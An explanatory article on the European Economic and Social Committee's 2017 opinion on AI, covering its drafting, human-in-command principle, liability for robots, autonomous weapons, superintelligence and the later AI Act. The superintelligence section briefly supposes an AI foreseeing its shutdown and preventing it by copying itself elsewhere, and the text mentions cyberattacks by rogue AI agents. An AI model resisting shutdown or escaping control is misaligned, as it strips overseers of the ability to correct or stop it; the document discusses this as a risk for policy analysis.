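# The European Economic and Social Committee's 2017 opinion on artificial intelligence

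## How the opinion was written and adopted

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) is a European Union body that advises the EU institutions on policy and legislation. Its members come from employers' organisations, trade unions and other civil society organisations. On 31 May 2017 the EESC adopted an opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) and its consequences for the single market, production, consumption, employment and society. Catelijne Muller, a Dutch former lawyer from the committee's trade union side, drafted it. The opinion covers eleven areas in which the EESC thought AI raised problems for society, from ethics and privacy to work, warfare and superintelligence. Its central recommendation is a "human-in-command" approach. In the EESC's press release on the opinion, *Artificial Intelligence*, Muller described this as an approach where "machines remain machines" and people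 keep control of them at all times. The EU had no general law on AI at the time, and the AI Act followed in 2024.

### The Committee and its procedure

The Treaty of Rome set up the EESC in 1957 to involve economic and social interest groups in building the common market. National governments nominate the members, and the Council of the EU appoints them for renewable five-year terms. Members sit in one of three groups, for employers, workers and civil society organisations. The third group includes farmers, consumers, professions and non-governmental organisations. The EESC says it currently has 329 members, and the treaties allow up to 350.

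According to the EESC's *Our work*, 70% of the Committee's opinions and reports are referrals from the Council, the Commission or the Parliament, and 21% are texts it writes on its own initiative. In a typical referral, the members comment on a law the Commission has already proposed. In an own-initiative opinion, they choose the subject themselves and can take it up before the Commission has proposed a law, as they did with AI. In June 2016 the European Parliament's science and technology panel, STOA, had already published an overview of the EU laws that robotics and AI would affect, and the EESC draws on it in paragraph 3.32 of the opinion.

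The EESC chose the subject of the AI opinion itself, and its opinions are not binding. Even where the treaties oblige the Parliament and the Council to consult the EESC, the two institutions decide what to do with the advice, as the European Court of Auditors noted in *The EU's advisory bodies* (2026). The Commission sends the EESC a quarterly summary of how it has responded to opinions, but the auditors found that the Committee did not systematically track whether its recommendations ended up in legislation. There is therefore no official measure of the influence of an opinion like the one on AI.

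The Bureau, which is the EESC's leadership, must first authorise an own-initiative opinion. The Committee's three groups, which represent employers, workers and other interests, then appoint a member as rapporteur to draft the text and steer it to the vote. They also appoint a study group, which usually has twelve members, with equal numbers from each group. The draft goes next to one of six sections, the standing committees that each cover a policy field, and finally to the plenary of all members, where it needs a simple majority. The EESC calls its way of working "dynamic compromise", meaning that members look for the broadest agreement they can get among the groups. Because the procedure is designed to produce large majorities, a large majority does not necessarily show strong enthusiasm for an opinion.

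### From the first decision to the vote

The EESC's *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017), the Polish edition of the opinion in the Official Journal, opens with the dates of the procedure. The plenary decided on 22 September 2016 to draw up the opinion, under Article 29(2) of the Committee's Rules of Procedure. The Section for the Single Market, Production and Consumption adopted its version on 4 May 2017. The plenary adopted the opinion on 31 May, the first day of its 526th session, and the Official Journal published it on 31 August as number C 288/01.

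The EESC's web page for the opinion, *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), gives 22 September 2016 as the date of a Bureau decision rather than a plenary one. Both descriptions may be right, because an own-initiative opinion needs a proposal from the Bureau and the agreement of a majority of the members, according to the documentation centre CVCE, and the two steps could easily have happened on the same day.

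The opinion took 251 days from the first decision to the final vote. Referrals were faster, averaging 97 days from assignment to plenary in 2019, according to the European Court of Auditors. But this opinion had no legislative deadline, and the subject was new to the rapporteur as well.

In *People need to stay in control with AI*, an interview for the Verbond van Verzekeraars, the Dutch insurers' association, Muller described how she came to write the opinion. She had always leaned towards the sciences but ended up in law. When she read a number of articles about AI, she was immediately interested and wondered whether somebody ought to keep an eye on the technology before it went wrong. She studied the subject further and wrote the text with Robert Went of the WRR, the scientific council that advises the Dutch government. Went had already worked on robots and jobs. Muller's background was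 in labour politics, and Aarhus University's speaker profile, *Catelijne Muller*, describes her as an EU policy adviser to several Dutch trade union confederations.

Went's name appears in neither the section's version nor the adopted one, presumably because Went was the rapporteur's outside expert. Rapporteurs may bring in an expert to advise and help with the drafting, but the rapporteur remains responsible for the text. The auditors found that experts had worked on 28 of the 30 EESC opinions they sampled from 2019 to 2024.

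Much less is on record about who else shaped the wording. The section's version, the EESC's *Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2017), lists Muller, Marie-Laurence Drillon (the official who handled the file) and Martin Siecker (the section's president). It doesn't list study group members or mention a hearing. Muller chaired an EESC study group on AI by June 2018, as Agence Europe reported in *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence* (2018), but that was a permanent body, not the group behind this draft. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the text came from bargaining between employers and unions and how much Muller and Went wrote themselves.

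### What the plenary changed

The opinion changed very little, and perhaps not at all, between the Dutch text of 4 May and the Polish text of 31 May. Both have the same five parts, the same headings and the same paragraph numbers from 1.1 to 5.4, and every recommendation in the first is also in the second. They even share a grammatical error in paragraph 3.19, on who will feel the effects of the new machines. In both languages, the sentence begins "not only low-skilled workers" and continues to the middle- and high-skilled without the "but also" that it needs.

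There are differences of wording, but they look like the work of translators:

- In paragraph 2.3 the EESC describes neural networks in Dutch as structures loosely based on the human brain. In Polish they work in a way close to the brain's, which is a stronger and less accurate claim.
- In 3.14, on AI that aims to influence children, the Committee is worried in Dutch and especially worried in Polish.
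- In 3.38 the Dutch text reports an allegation, that algorithms had predicted and steered people's behaviour. The Polish text makes it a general statement about what algorithms can do.

A late amendment could lie behind the second of these. None of them alters what the EESC asked for.

This is a little surprising, because at least one observer expected members to disagree. On the day of the vote, *Livestream* (Perlongo, 2017), a notice on the robotics site Robohub, announced a debate in which the Committee would "express conflicting views on certain issues", above all on legal personality for robots. The European Parliament had recently suggested that the Commission look into such a status, and Muller's draft rejected it. Any objections members may have raised did not change that position. Both versions reject the status in paragraphs 1.12 and 3.33, for the same reasons.

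The EESC adopted the opinion by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions. The 17 members who voted against or abstained were too few for any of the three groups to have opposed it in large numbers. The EESC published only the vote totals, which don't identify the three opponents, and the adopted text has no annex with rejected amendments or a counter-opinion.

The Committee's consensus on AI did not last. When it later adopted an opinion on AI at work, the Employers' Group proposed a full counter-opinion, arguing for full use of the existing legal framework. The counter-opinion lost by 112 votes to 136, with 11 abstentions, but it won more than the third of the votes required for the EESC to append it to the opinion, as the Bulgarian Industrial Association's *EESC Employers' Group Lodges Counter-Opinion* reports. Agreement was probably easier in 2017 because the Committee was asking for ethical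 codes, standards and a review of existing law, and was not considering a regulation whose costs anyone could estimate.

### How the text defines AI

The opinion fills nine pages of the Official Journal. Part 1 gives the conclusions and recommendations, part 2 explains what AI is, and part 3, by far the longest, covers opportunities and threats. Part 4 is about research funding and public data for AI that serves people. In part 5 the EESC asks policymakers, industry, unions, academics and others to watch jointly for "game-changers", meaning both sudden leaps in what AI can do and social shocks such as large job losses with no prospect of replacement jobs. The EESC also undertakes to shape and centralise the public debate on AI (paragraphs 1.2 and 5.4) and offers to help review EU law (paragraph 1.12).

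On the definition of AI the EESC starts by conceding, in paragraph 2.1, that no precise one has general acceptance. It treats the term as a container for several fields:

- cognitive computing, meaning algorithms that reason and understand at a higher, more human level;
- machine learning, meaning algorithms that teach themselves tasks;
- augmented intelligence, meaning cooperation between people and machines;
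- AI robotics, meaning AI built into robots.

These share the aim of automating intelligent behaviour. The Committee's examples of such behaviour include reasoning, planning, learning, creating and even dreaming.

This definition is loose. It explains artificial intelligence in terms of intelligent behaviour, and it mixes techniques, such as machine learning, with ways of using them. Augmented intelligence, which the EESC recommends in part 3, is a way of organising work that is possible with almost any technique. The looseness does limited harm in a text about social effects, since most of the recommendations concern what systems do to people rather than how they are built, but a law would need a tighter definition.

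In paragraph 2.2, the Committee divides AI roughly into narrow AI, which can carry out specific tasks, and general AI, which could carry out any intellectual task that a human can. It adds in 2.3 that recent progress had come in narrow AI, thanks to faster computers, large amounts of data and machine learning, in which an algorithm learns from training data to recognise patterns and draw up rules. Muller gave the standard illustration in her interview with the Verbond van Verzekeraars, saying that a system that excels at chess or Go will not suddenly drive a car or make a medical diagnosis, and that general AI did not yet exist. The division leaves no obvious place for a system that handles many kinds of task but not all of them. The opinion also has a heading for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, but does not define the term.

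At the end of Part 2, in paragraph 2.5, the Committee states that the AI market was worth about USD 664 million and would grow to USD 38.8 billion by 2025, but it names no source. The most likely source is the market research firm Tractica, which predicted in *Artificial Intelligence Revenue to Reach $36.8 Billion Worldwide by 2025* that annual revenue would rise from $643.7 million in 2016 to $36.8 billion in 2025. These figures differ slightly from the opinion's, so the Committee may have used another edition or a second-hand report.

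The EESC's forecast of AI revenue in 2025 was already out of date when the plenary voted. In the same month, IP Carrier's *AI revenue to reach 60 billion by 2025* (2017) reported a new Tractica projection of $59.8 billion, and in December Tractica's *Artificial Intelligence Software Market Reach $89.8 Billion Annual Worldwide Revenue by 2025* (2017) raised it again. Across the three forecasts, the estimate of revenue for 2016 also rose, from $643.7 million to $1.4 billion and then to $3.2 billion. Since 2016 was already over, this fivefold difference mostly reflects disagreement over what counts as AI. Estimates for 2025 have the same problem. MarketsandMarkets' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Market* (2025) gives $371.71 billion, while Precedence Research's *Artificial Intelligence Market Size Worth USD 3,680.47 Bn By 2034* (2025) gives $757.58 billion. Taken at face value, these estimates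 mean the EESC's figure was between ten and twenty times too low. The EESC was right that the market would grow, and none of its recommendations depend on the amount.

### Eleven areas, twelve headings

In paragraph 1.5 the Committee lists eleven areas in which AI raises challenges for society. Part 3 discusses them in turn but has twelve headings, lettered a to l.

| Heading in part 3 | Paragraphs | Area in paragraph 1.5 |
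|---|---|---|
| a) Ethics | 3.4–3.6 | Ethics |
| b) Safety | 3.7–3.8 | Safety |
| c) Transparency, comprehensibility, controllability and explainability | 3.9–3.12 | Transparency and explainability |
| d) Privacy | 3.13–3.15 | Privacy |
| e) Norms, standards and infrastructure | 3.16–3.17 | (none) |
| f) Work, employment, working conditions and social systems | 3.18–3.25 | Work |
| g) Education and skills | 3.26–3.27 | Education and skills |
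| h) Accessibility, social (in)equality, inclusiveness and distribution | 3.28–3.31 | (In)equality and inclusiveness |
| i) Laws and regulations | 3.32–3.35 | Laws and regulations |
| j) Governance and democracy | 3.36–3.38 | Governance and democracy |
| k) Warfare | 3.39–3.40 | Warfare |
| l) Superintelligence | 3.41–3.42 | Superintelligence |

The extra heading is "norms, standards and infrastructure". Leaving it off the list makes some sense, because standards and shared data are remedies the EESC proposes, not problems that AI causes. But the Committee was inconsistent, since its press release includes "standards" among the areas and still gives the total as eleven. Aarhus University later described Muller as the rapporteur of an opinion with twelve domains. Work gets the most space, eight paragraphs, which fits the rapporteur's trade union background. Superintelligence gets two, in which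 the Committee also regrets that the topic overshadows the debate about AI already in use.

The press in 2017 mostly worked from the press release. Eurasia Review's *Artificial Intelligence* reprinted it, and Robohub's *Artificial intelligence* ran a rough English rendering. The London business paper City A.M. wrote its own article, *Artificial Intelligence is a threat to society*, and got several things wrong. It attributed the findings to the EESC's Workers' Group and called Muller the group's spokesperson, although the whole Committee, including employers, had just adopted the text by 159 votes to 3. The headline also omits the EESC's view, in paragraph 3.1, that it is virtually undisputed that AI can bring society great benefits. The Committee opposed legal status for robots because it feared moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost of a failure, but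 City A.M. reported this as a fear about the effect on morality.

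## Human control, liability, weapons and superintelligence

The press release had "human-in-command" in its title, so most of the 2017 coverage used the phrase. The opinion defines it in one sentence in paragraph 1.6, where the EESC asks for responsible, safe and useful development of AI, in which machines remain machines and people keep control over them at all times. Paragraph 3.42 has nearly the same sentence, except that in the Dutch text people will be *able* to keep control. The Polish edition has this weaker wording in both paragraphs.

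If people had to exercise control at every moment, the principle would rule out self-driving cars and automated financial trading, both of which the Committee lists without objection as existing applications in paragraph 2.4. The Committee presumably meant that people must always be able to step in. Even that is demanding, since a trading program can complete many trades before anyone notices a mistake.

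The European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee had already made this demand four months earlier. Its *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) called it essential to guarantee human control over intelligent machines at all times. In the EESC's press release, Muller explained that she meant more than technical control, and that people should also decide "if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives". The closest passage in the opinion is paragraph 3.12, where the EESC wants policymakers to establish which decisions AI systems may take and when a person should intervene.

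The phrase therefore covers both technical control and social choice. Technical control means that a running system and the organisation around it allow somebody to see what the system is doing, correct it and switch it off. Social choice means deciding whether the system should be there at all. Either can exist without the other. For example, a hospital can give its doctors an override button for a diagnostic system that no patient agreed to, and a parliament can ban a kind of AI without knowing anything about its controls.

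Social choice is the more ambitious and the vaguer of the two ideas. Muller said it was "up to us" whether AI should provide care or make medical decisions. But "us" could mean patients, doctors, hospital boards or voters, and these groups may well disagree.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI defined human-in-command alongside two related terms. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the definitions in a footnote:

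- **Human-in-the-loop:** a person takes part in each decision that the system makes, although this is often impossible or undesirable.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** people can intervene while they design the system, and they monitor it while it runs.
- **Human-in-command:** people can oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide when and how to use it. They may decide not to use it in a particular situation, set how much discretion staff have, or make sure that someone can override its decisions.

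Mortgage applications, which the EESC mentions in paragraph 3.10, illustrate three forms of human control. With a human in the loop, a bank employee approves or rejects each application after seeing the system's advice. With a human on the loop, the system decides, while staff watch the results and step in when something looks wrong. With a human in command, the bank decides whether to use AI to assess applications at all, for which loans, and what its employees may overrule. This is a higher-level decision, so the bank could choose either of the other two arrangements.

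The Commission nevertheless treated human-in-command as one of three options, whereas the EESC had made it a condition for all AI. In the Commission's 2019 text, oversight may come from an in-the-loop, on-the-loop "or" in-command approach, although its web page, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, has "and". It is again unclear whether a human must actually intervene or only be able to. In the guidelines' wording, reproduced in *Human Agency and Oversight*, a human in the loop needs only the capability to intervene in every cycle, but the Commission left out the word "capability".

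According to Agence Europe, Muller proposed a more practical approach in June 2018, in which the degree of risk would determine who decides. People would make high-risk decisions, possibly with a machine's help. A machine could make other decisions if a human could explain its reasons, which was what being "in command" now required.

That is much less than control at all times, but Muller's rule, applied strictly, would still have kept many neural networks from deciding even minor matters. In paragraph 3.11 the EESC describes neural networks as often being black boxes, with no mechanism for explaining what happens inside them.

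### Human oversight in the AI Act

The AI Act deals with human control mainly in Article 14. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended up to 27 July 2026, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
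- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

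The power to override a system, or not to use it, comes from the same ideas as the expert group's definition of command. But Article 14 covers only high-risk systems that someone has already decided to introduce. To the extent that EU lawmakers made the broader choice about which AI to allow, they did so in the Act's chapter on prohibited practices. Article 14 is also weaker than Muller's 2018 rule, because it lets a high-risk system make the decision itself as long as somebody can overrule it, and requires human confirmation only for biometric matches. It does not bind anyone yet, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

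It is unclear how well such oversight will work. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, defines it as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The EDPS considers several common assumptions about oversight wrong, including that operators have the authority to decide, that they have suitable means of overriding the system, and that systems combining people and machines work better.

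Human oversight is also difficult to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls it an open problem to determine when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough. According to the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, the Spanish AI regulator, a European technical standard on the subject was still in development in December 2025.

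AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, make human control harder. As ethical.institute's *Principle 01* points out, an agent can take hundreds of actions in one task, so people can't review them all, but reviewing none may be negligent. The institute recommends assessing the consequences of errors before automating a decision and limiting what a system may do alone. Human-in-command is therefore more useful for agents than human-in-the-loop, because people can still choose the task, restrict the agent's permissions and decide when it must stop and ask. But they can't follow everything it does, so they have control "at all times" only in a loose sense.

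### The case against legal personality

That machines should remain machines also has a legal side. Paragraph 3.33 starts from the question of who is liable when an AI system causes damage, especially if it has gone on learning after people started using it. The European Parliament had asked the Commission to look into an "e-personality" for robots, which would make the robots themselves liable. The EESC opposes this, for robots and for AI in general, with an argument that has four premises:

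1. Liability law makes people behave more carefully.
2. If liability moves from the maker to the robot, this effect may disappear, because the maker no longer bears the risk.
3. People could misuse the new legal form.
4. Limited liability for companies is not a fair comparison, because with companies a natural person is always ultimately liable.

The EESC's position paper of January 2019 repeats the conclusion in English and places the moral hazard "in both the development and use of AI", so the Committee was worried about careless users as well as careless developers.

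The first premise is widely accepted. US senators from both parties relied on it when they pushed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models, as Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports. How far liability encourages care in practice depends on whether victims can prove their case and whether the defendant can pay.

The second premise holds only if the robot's liability replaces the maker's. A law could make both liable, much as an employer can be liable alongside an employee. Even if the robot alone were liable, someone would have to fund the compensation. If the maker had to insure the robot, and premiums rose with the damage it caused, the maker would still pay for carelessness. A single flat payment at the time of sale would remove most of the maker's financial incentive to be careful. The Parliament had left both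 possibilities open, so the EESC had reason to worry, but the danger it identified applies only to some versions of electronic personality.

The Committee gives no example of misuse. An obvious one would be a company that assigns its most dangerous operations to a robot with almost no assets, so that victims who win in court receive little or no compensation.

The premise about companies is wrong as stated. A limited company is liable for its own debts with its own assets. Its shareholders, which may be other companies, can normally lose only what they invested. There are exceptions: directors are liable for their own wrongdoing, and courts sometimes hold owners liable in cases of abuse. When a company without enough assets or insurance causes a disaster, it is quite possible that nobody will pay the victims in full.

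The EESC would have done better to make the weaker, true claim that people always run a company and can lose their money, their jobs or, if they commit crimes, their freedom. A robot has nothing comparable to lose. Limited liability also creates moral hazard, which lawmakers try to contain with compulsory insurance and capital requirements in risky industries. The Committee did not need to reject the comparison with companies, because it is a reason to be careful with electronic persons.

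Muller made a similar claim about criminal law in 2018, when Agence Europe quoted her as saying that "there will always be a natural person to pursue". She called criminal liability for machines absurd. This position is easier to defend because punishing a machine makes little sense, but there may be nobody to convict if no one could have foreseen what the system did.

### The Parliament's side of the argument

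The European Parliament (2017) had been cautious about electronic personality. Paragraph 59 of its resolution lists this last of six options, as a long-run possibility for "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots". Under paragraph 56 of its committee report, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot, at least for the present.

The reasons are in recitals AB to AI of the same report. The existing rules worked when someone could trace the damage to a particular person who could have foreseen and avoided it. A robot that learns from experience may do something that neither its manufacturer, owner nor user could have foreseen. Under the 1985 product liability directive, the victim also had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, which is hard with a machine whose behaviour keeps changing.

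The best argument for the proposal was that it would make compensation easier to get. A victim could sue the robot alone, without finding out which of several companies had made the mistake. Under paragraph 59(e), a registration number would link the robot to a fund, and anyone dealing with the robot could look up who had paid into the fund. The EESC focused on deterrence and hardly discussed whether victims would be compensated.

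However, the Parliament's other options can deliver the same benefit. Compulsory insurance, with a fund for uninsured damage, gives the victim someone to claim from without making the robot a legal person, so electronic personality adds little. The EESC could also have objected to paragraph 59(c), which would limit the liability of manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who contributed to a fund. That could weaken their reasons for care in the way the Committee feared, even if robots had no legal personality.

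Out-Law News quoted other opponents, who objected that an electronic person would blur the line between the living and the inert and eventually demote humankind to the rank of a machine. The EESC's argument does not depend on any view of what robots are, so it is useful to people who disagree about that.

### EU liability law in December 2026

The EU has not made robots or AI systems legal persons. It has kept liability with companies and revised the rules on defective products, which is close to what the EESC wanted. In paragraph 3.33, the EESC asked for a study of whether existing law on product liability, strict liability and the victim's own fault was adequate.

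The new product liability directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and Inside Privacy notes that products now include AI and other software. Victims can also claim for psychological harm and for property damage of any amount.

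Some of the changes address problems that the Parliament described in 2017. In certain cases, courts may presume what the victim would otherwise have to prove, a change that Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* calls friendly to claimants. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026) explains for small Austrian firms that a manufacturer can also be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates, as long as it still controls the software.

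The directive will take effect unevenly. It applies only to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so older systems stay under the old rules. By June 2026, only about a third of member states had published draft laws, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Januschewsky reports that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

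The liability rules also have gaps. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault when the agent injures someone, but not when it loses a customer's money. Its example is JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the losses that its AI agent causes.

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims who sue under national rules on fault, but withdrew it in 2025. Incidents with AI agents have since led to calls for new legislation. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the withdrawal with Brando Benifei, a Social Democrat MEP, and asks who is responsible when a system causes harm during testing, before its commercial release. Product liability fits that case poorly because the system is not yet on the market. The centrist parties in the Parliament disagree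 about bringing AI liability rules back, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

### Autonomous weapons and cyberwarfare

The opinion is not quite consistent on weapons. In paragraph 1.14 the EESC supports the call by Human Rights Watch and other organisations for a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. Paragraph 3.39 repeats this support but adds that such a ban should be seriously examined and considered, which would usually happen before supporting it. The extra sentence may have been a concession to members with doubts, but it was already in the section's version of 4 May, so it did not come from the plenary.

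The Committee doesn't define autonomous weapons or give an argument for the ban. It could have based one on its human-in-command principle, since humans no longer control the decision to kill when a weapon selects its own targets. The AI Act exempts systems that serve only military purposes, so Article 14 does not require a stop button on them.

The Committee also thought a ban would not be enough, because armed forces can use AI in cyberwarfare too, and it wanted the UN talks on autonomous weapons to cover this. The Polish edition garbles the point about the ban into a claim that dealing adequately with AI in war is not enough. The recommendation on cyberwarfare has aged well, since the cyberattacks by rogue AI agents that worried the US senators needed no robots or conventional weapons, although they were not acts of war.

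Paragraph 3.40 is less convincing. The EESC wants to keep AI out of the hands of people or regimes that would use it for terrorism, but doesn't say how. This aim is hard to reconcile with its call for open-source AI infrastructure, since anyone can download open-source software. In paragraph 64 of its resolution, the European Parliament at least named an instrument, the EU's export controls on goods and software with both civilian and military uses.

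The talks that the EESC welcomed began in Geneva in November 2017, under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 the participating states agreed on eleven guiding principles. One of them is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. The EESC took much the same view of liability. In 2023 the states asked their expert group to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference in 2026. The UN General Assembly voted for wider consultations in December 2024, by 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions.

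The convention has no protocol in force that bans autonomous weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol. Once adopted, a protocol takes effect only six months after twenty states have accepted it. UN members discuss cyberwarfare in a separate forum on the security of information technology.

### Superintelligence

The EESC discusses superintelligence last. Paragraph 3.41 reports a warning by the physicist Stephen Hawking that general AI *will* mean the end of humanity, because from then on AI will develop faster than people can follow. Hawking had been more cautious in a 2014 BBC interview, saying that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

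The Committee then mentions that some experts want a "kill switch" or "reset button" for a runaway or superintelligent system, but it does not endorse the idea. The Parliament had gone further, telling designers in the annex to its resolution to build in kill switches where this was consistent with reasonable design objectives. Such a switch makes sense for a factory robot, but a superintelligent system might foresee the shutdown and prevent it, for example by copying itself elsewhere.

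The Committee's answer, in paragraph 3.42, is again human-in-command. But nobody knows how to guarantee control over a system far more capable than the people controlling it. If control at all times is a condition and no one can meet it, no one should build such a system. Muller's "if" allows that conclusion, but the Committee does not draw it.

The Committee says in points 1.3 and 3.42 that the discussion of superintelligence is important but overshadows the debate about AI already in use. It offers no evidence for this. In 2017 the claim was hardly true of the EU institutions, though it may have been true of newspapers. The Legal Affairs Committee's long report on robotics has one short recital on AI that might surpass human intellectual capacity, and a great deal on liability, jobs, cars and care robots.

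The EESC was right to insist on present harms, but wrong to treat them and superintelligence as competing concerns. By late 2026, that contrast has become less useful. Whether an AI system will stay within the limits people set for it used to be mainly a question about superintelligence. It is now also a practical question about agents that companies already run, and the same research on control is relevant to both.

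### Watching for game-changers

Part 5 of the opinion offers a more useful response to uncertainty. The EESC admits in paragraph 5.1 that nobody can yet see the full social impact of AI, and proposes close joint monitoring for "game-changers". These include leaps in ability that could signal general AI, and social shocks such as job losses, unsafe situations, system failures and unexpected international developments. The aim is to respond in time with policy, legislation, self-regulation or social dialogue (5.3).

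This was sensible advice in 2017, and it takes the possibility of general AI more seriously than the remarks about overshadowing do. The leading AI systems of late 2026 write software, prove mathematical theorems and work through long tasks as agents. They are surely a leap of the kind paragraph 5.2 describes, whether or not they count as general AI.

The Committee set no thresholds, so people could always disagree about whether a game-changer had arrived. It also gave the job to nearly everyone and did not say which developments should lead to which measures. These weaknesses show in the liability debate, where the Commission dropped its proposal in 2025 and pressure for a new one grew only after what Jahangir calls "recent incidents involving AI agents". The AI Act now assigns part of the job to named bodies, with rules on sharing information about serious incidents and on supervising providers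 of general-purpose models.

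## Ethics, safety, transparency, privacy and democracy

Most of the EESC's demands concern AI already in use in 2017, for example in banks, police forces, toys and social media. The EU's main response is the AI Act. As the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) explains, the Act regulates AI systems according to their risk and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. It bans a few practices and sets detailed duties for high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or borrowers. Chatbot providers mainly have to make sure that users know they are dealing with a machine, and most other AI systems face few new duties. The EESC did not rank systems by risk in 2017 and applied its demands to AI in general.

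### Biased data and an ethical code

In paragraph 3.5 the EESC gives two reasons why AI systems may be unfair. Their developers were mostly young white men, who might build cultural and gender disparities into the systems, knowingly or not. The systems also learn from data, which are easy to manipulate and can contain errors or reflect prejudice, though many people believe data are objective by definition. The Committee therefore wants training data to be correct, varied, deep enough and unbiased.

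The Committee treats these two problems as one, but they need different remedies. If a bank's staff used to refuse women more often than men with the same income, a model that learns from their decisions will do the same, whoever programs it. A more varied team might notice the bias sooner, but somebody still has to check the data. Muller told the Verbond van Verzekeraars about an American system that helped judges decide on bail. It turned out to be biased against black people, and nobody understood how that was possible.

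Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for bias, and the data must be representative enough and as free of errors as possible. This can conflict with privacy, because a provider may need to know people's ethnicity to find out whether a model treats ethnic groups differently, and data protection law normally forbids it to process that information. The 2026 amendment to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened the legal basis for such checks, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The EESC asked for both privacy and unbiased data without discussing the conflict. The EU has done little that is binding to increase diversity among AI developers. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), its first AI strategy, called for more women and people of diverse backgrounds in AI development, but the AI Act mentions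 diverse teams only as a subject for voluntary codes of conduct.

The EESC's main demand on ethics was a code of ethics for developing, deploying and using AI. In paragraph 1.7 it lists the principles: human dignity, integrity, freedom, privacy, cultural and gender diversity, and human rights. The Committee was inconsistent about where the code should apply. In paragraph 3.6 it calls for a uniform global code, but in the EESC's press release Muller asks for a "pan-European" one. A European code would be much easier to get because it would not need the agreement of the United States or China.

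The Commission's expert group on AI finished the EU's code, a set of voluntary ethics guidelines, in 2019. Muller, who was a member of the group, summarizes the guidelines as requiring AI to comply with the law, be ethically responsible, and be technically and socially robust. In *Artificial intelligence for Europe (communication)*, its reply to the Commission's strategy, the EESC had asked the Commission and the member states to develop ethics guidelines together.

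### Internal and external safety

In paragraph 3.7, the EESC distinguishes internal from external safety. Internal safety concerns whether a system is well programmed, effective, reliable and resistant to crashes and hacking. External safety concerns what happens when people use the system in society, including in unfamiliar, critical or unpredictable situations, and when it continues to learn after its introduction. A self-driving car is internally safe if its software keeps working and nobody can take over the brakes, but it could still be externally unsafe, for example if it ignores a police officer directing traffic by hand.

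The Committee wants AI systems to be used only if they meet specific requirements for both (3.8). Policymakers, specialists, companies and civil society organisations should set these requirements together. Nobody can test a system in every unpredictable situation. At best, a developer can test many unusual ones and show that the system slows down, stops or calls for help when it doesn't recognise what is happening. Approval is also a problem if a system keeps learning after its introduction, because it is no longer the system that was tested.

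The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems only. Before selling one, the provider must show that it is accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. If the system keeps learning, the provider can describe the expected changes in advance, and only other substantial changes require a new assessment. The provider usually carries out the assessment itself. The EESC had objected to this in its opinion on the draft Act and asked for independent checks for all high-risk AI.

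### Decisions that nobody can explain

The EESC asks in 3.12 for AI systems that are transparent, understandable and controllable, and whose workings people can explain afterwards. Its examples are policing, mortgage applications and admission to insurance.

Suppose a bank's system estimates each applicant's risk of default, refuses everyone above 5%, and gives one applicant 7%. If the bank uses a simple scorecard, an employee can see how many points the applicant lost for existing debts or a short employment history. A neural network may combine hundreds of details in ways that no employee can follow, but the bank can change one detail at a time and run the application again. If the risk falls to 4% with €8,000 less debt, the applicant knows what to change, but if a different postcode has the same effect, the bank may be discriminating.

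This method explains something about an individual decision, though not how the network produced it. It was already possible in 2017, so the Committee went too far when it wrote in 3.11 that no mechanisms for explanation existed. The Court of Justice of the EU accepted a similar approach in February 2025, in a case about a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), she was entitled to an explanation of how the company had used her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result could be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not.

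In the same interview, Muller gives the example of a municipality that uses a system to look for benefit fraud. When a flagged resident asks why, the municipality can only answer that the system flagged them, though by law it has to give reasons. Learning which details would have prevented the flag would help the resident less here, and publishing those details could help real fraudsters. Residents need to know which data the municipality used so that they can correct mistakes. The municipality needs evidence of its own before it stops a payment. Even good evidence against one resident does not show that the choice of whom to investigate was fair to the others.

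In 2020, a Dutch court stopped the use of SyRI, a government system that combined data from different agencies to flag possible fraud, because the law behind it was not transparent enough and violated the right to private life.

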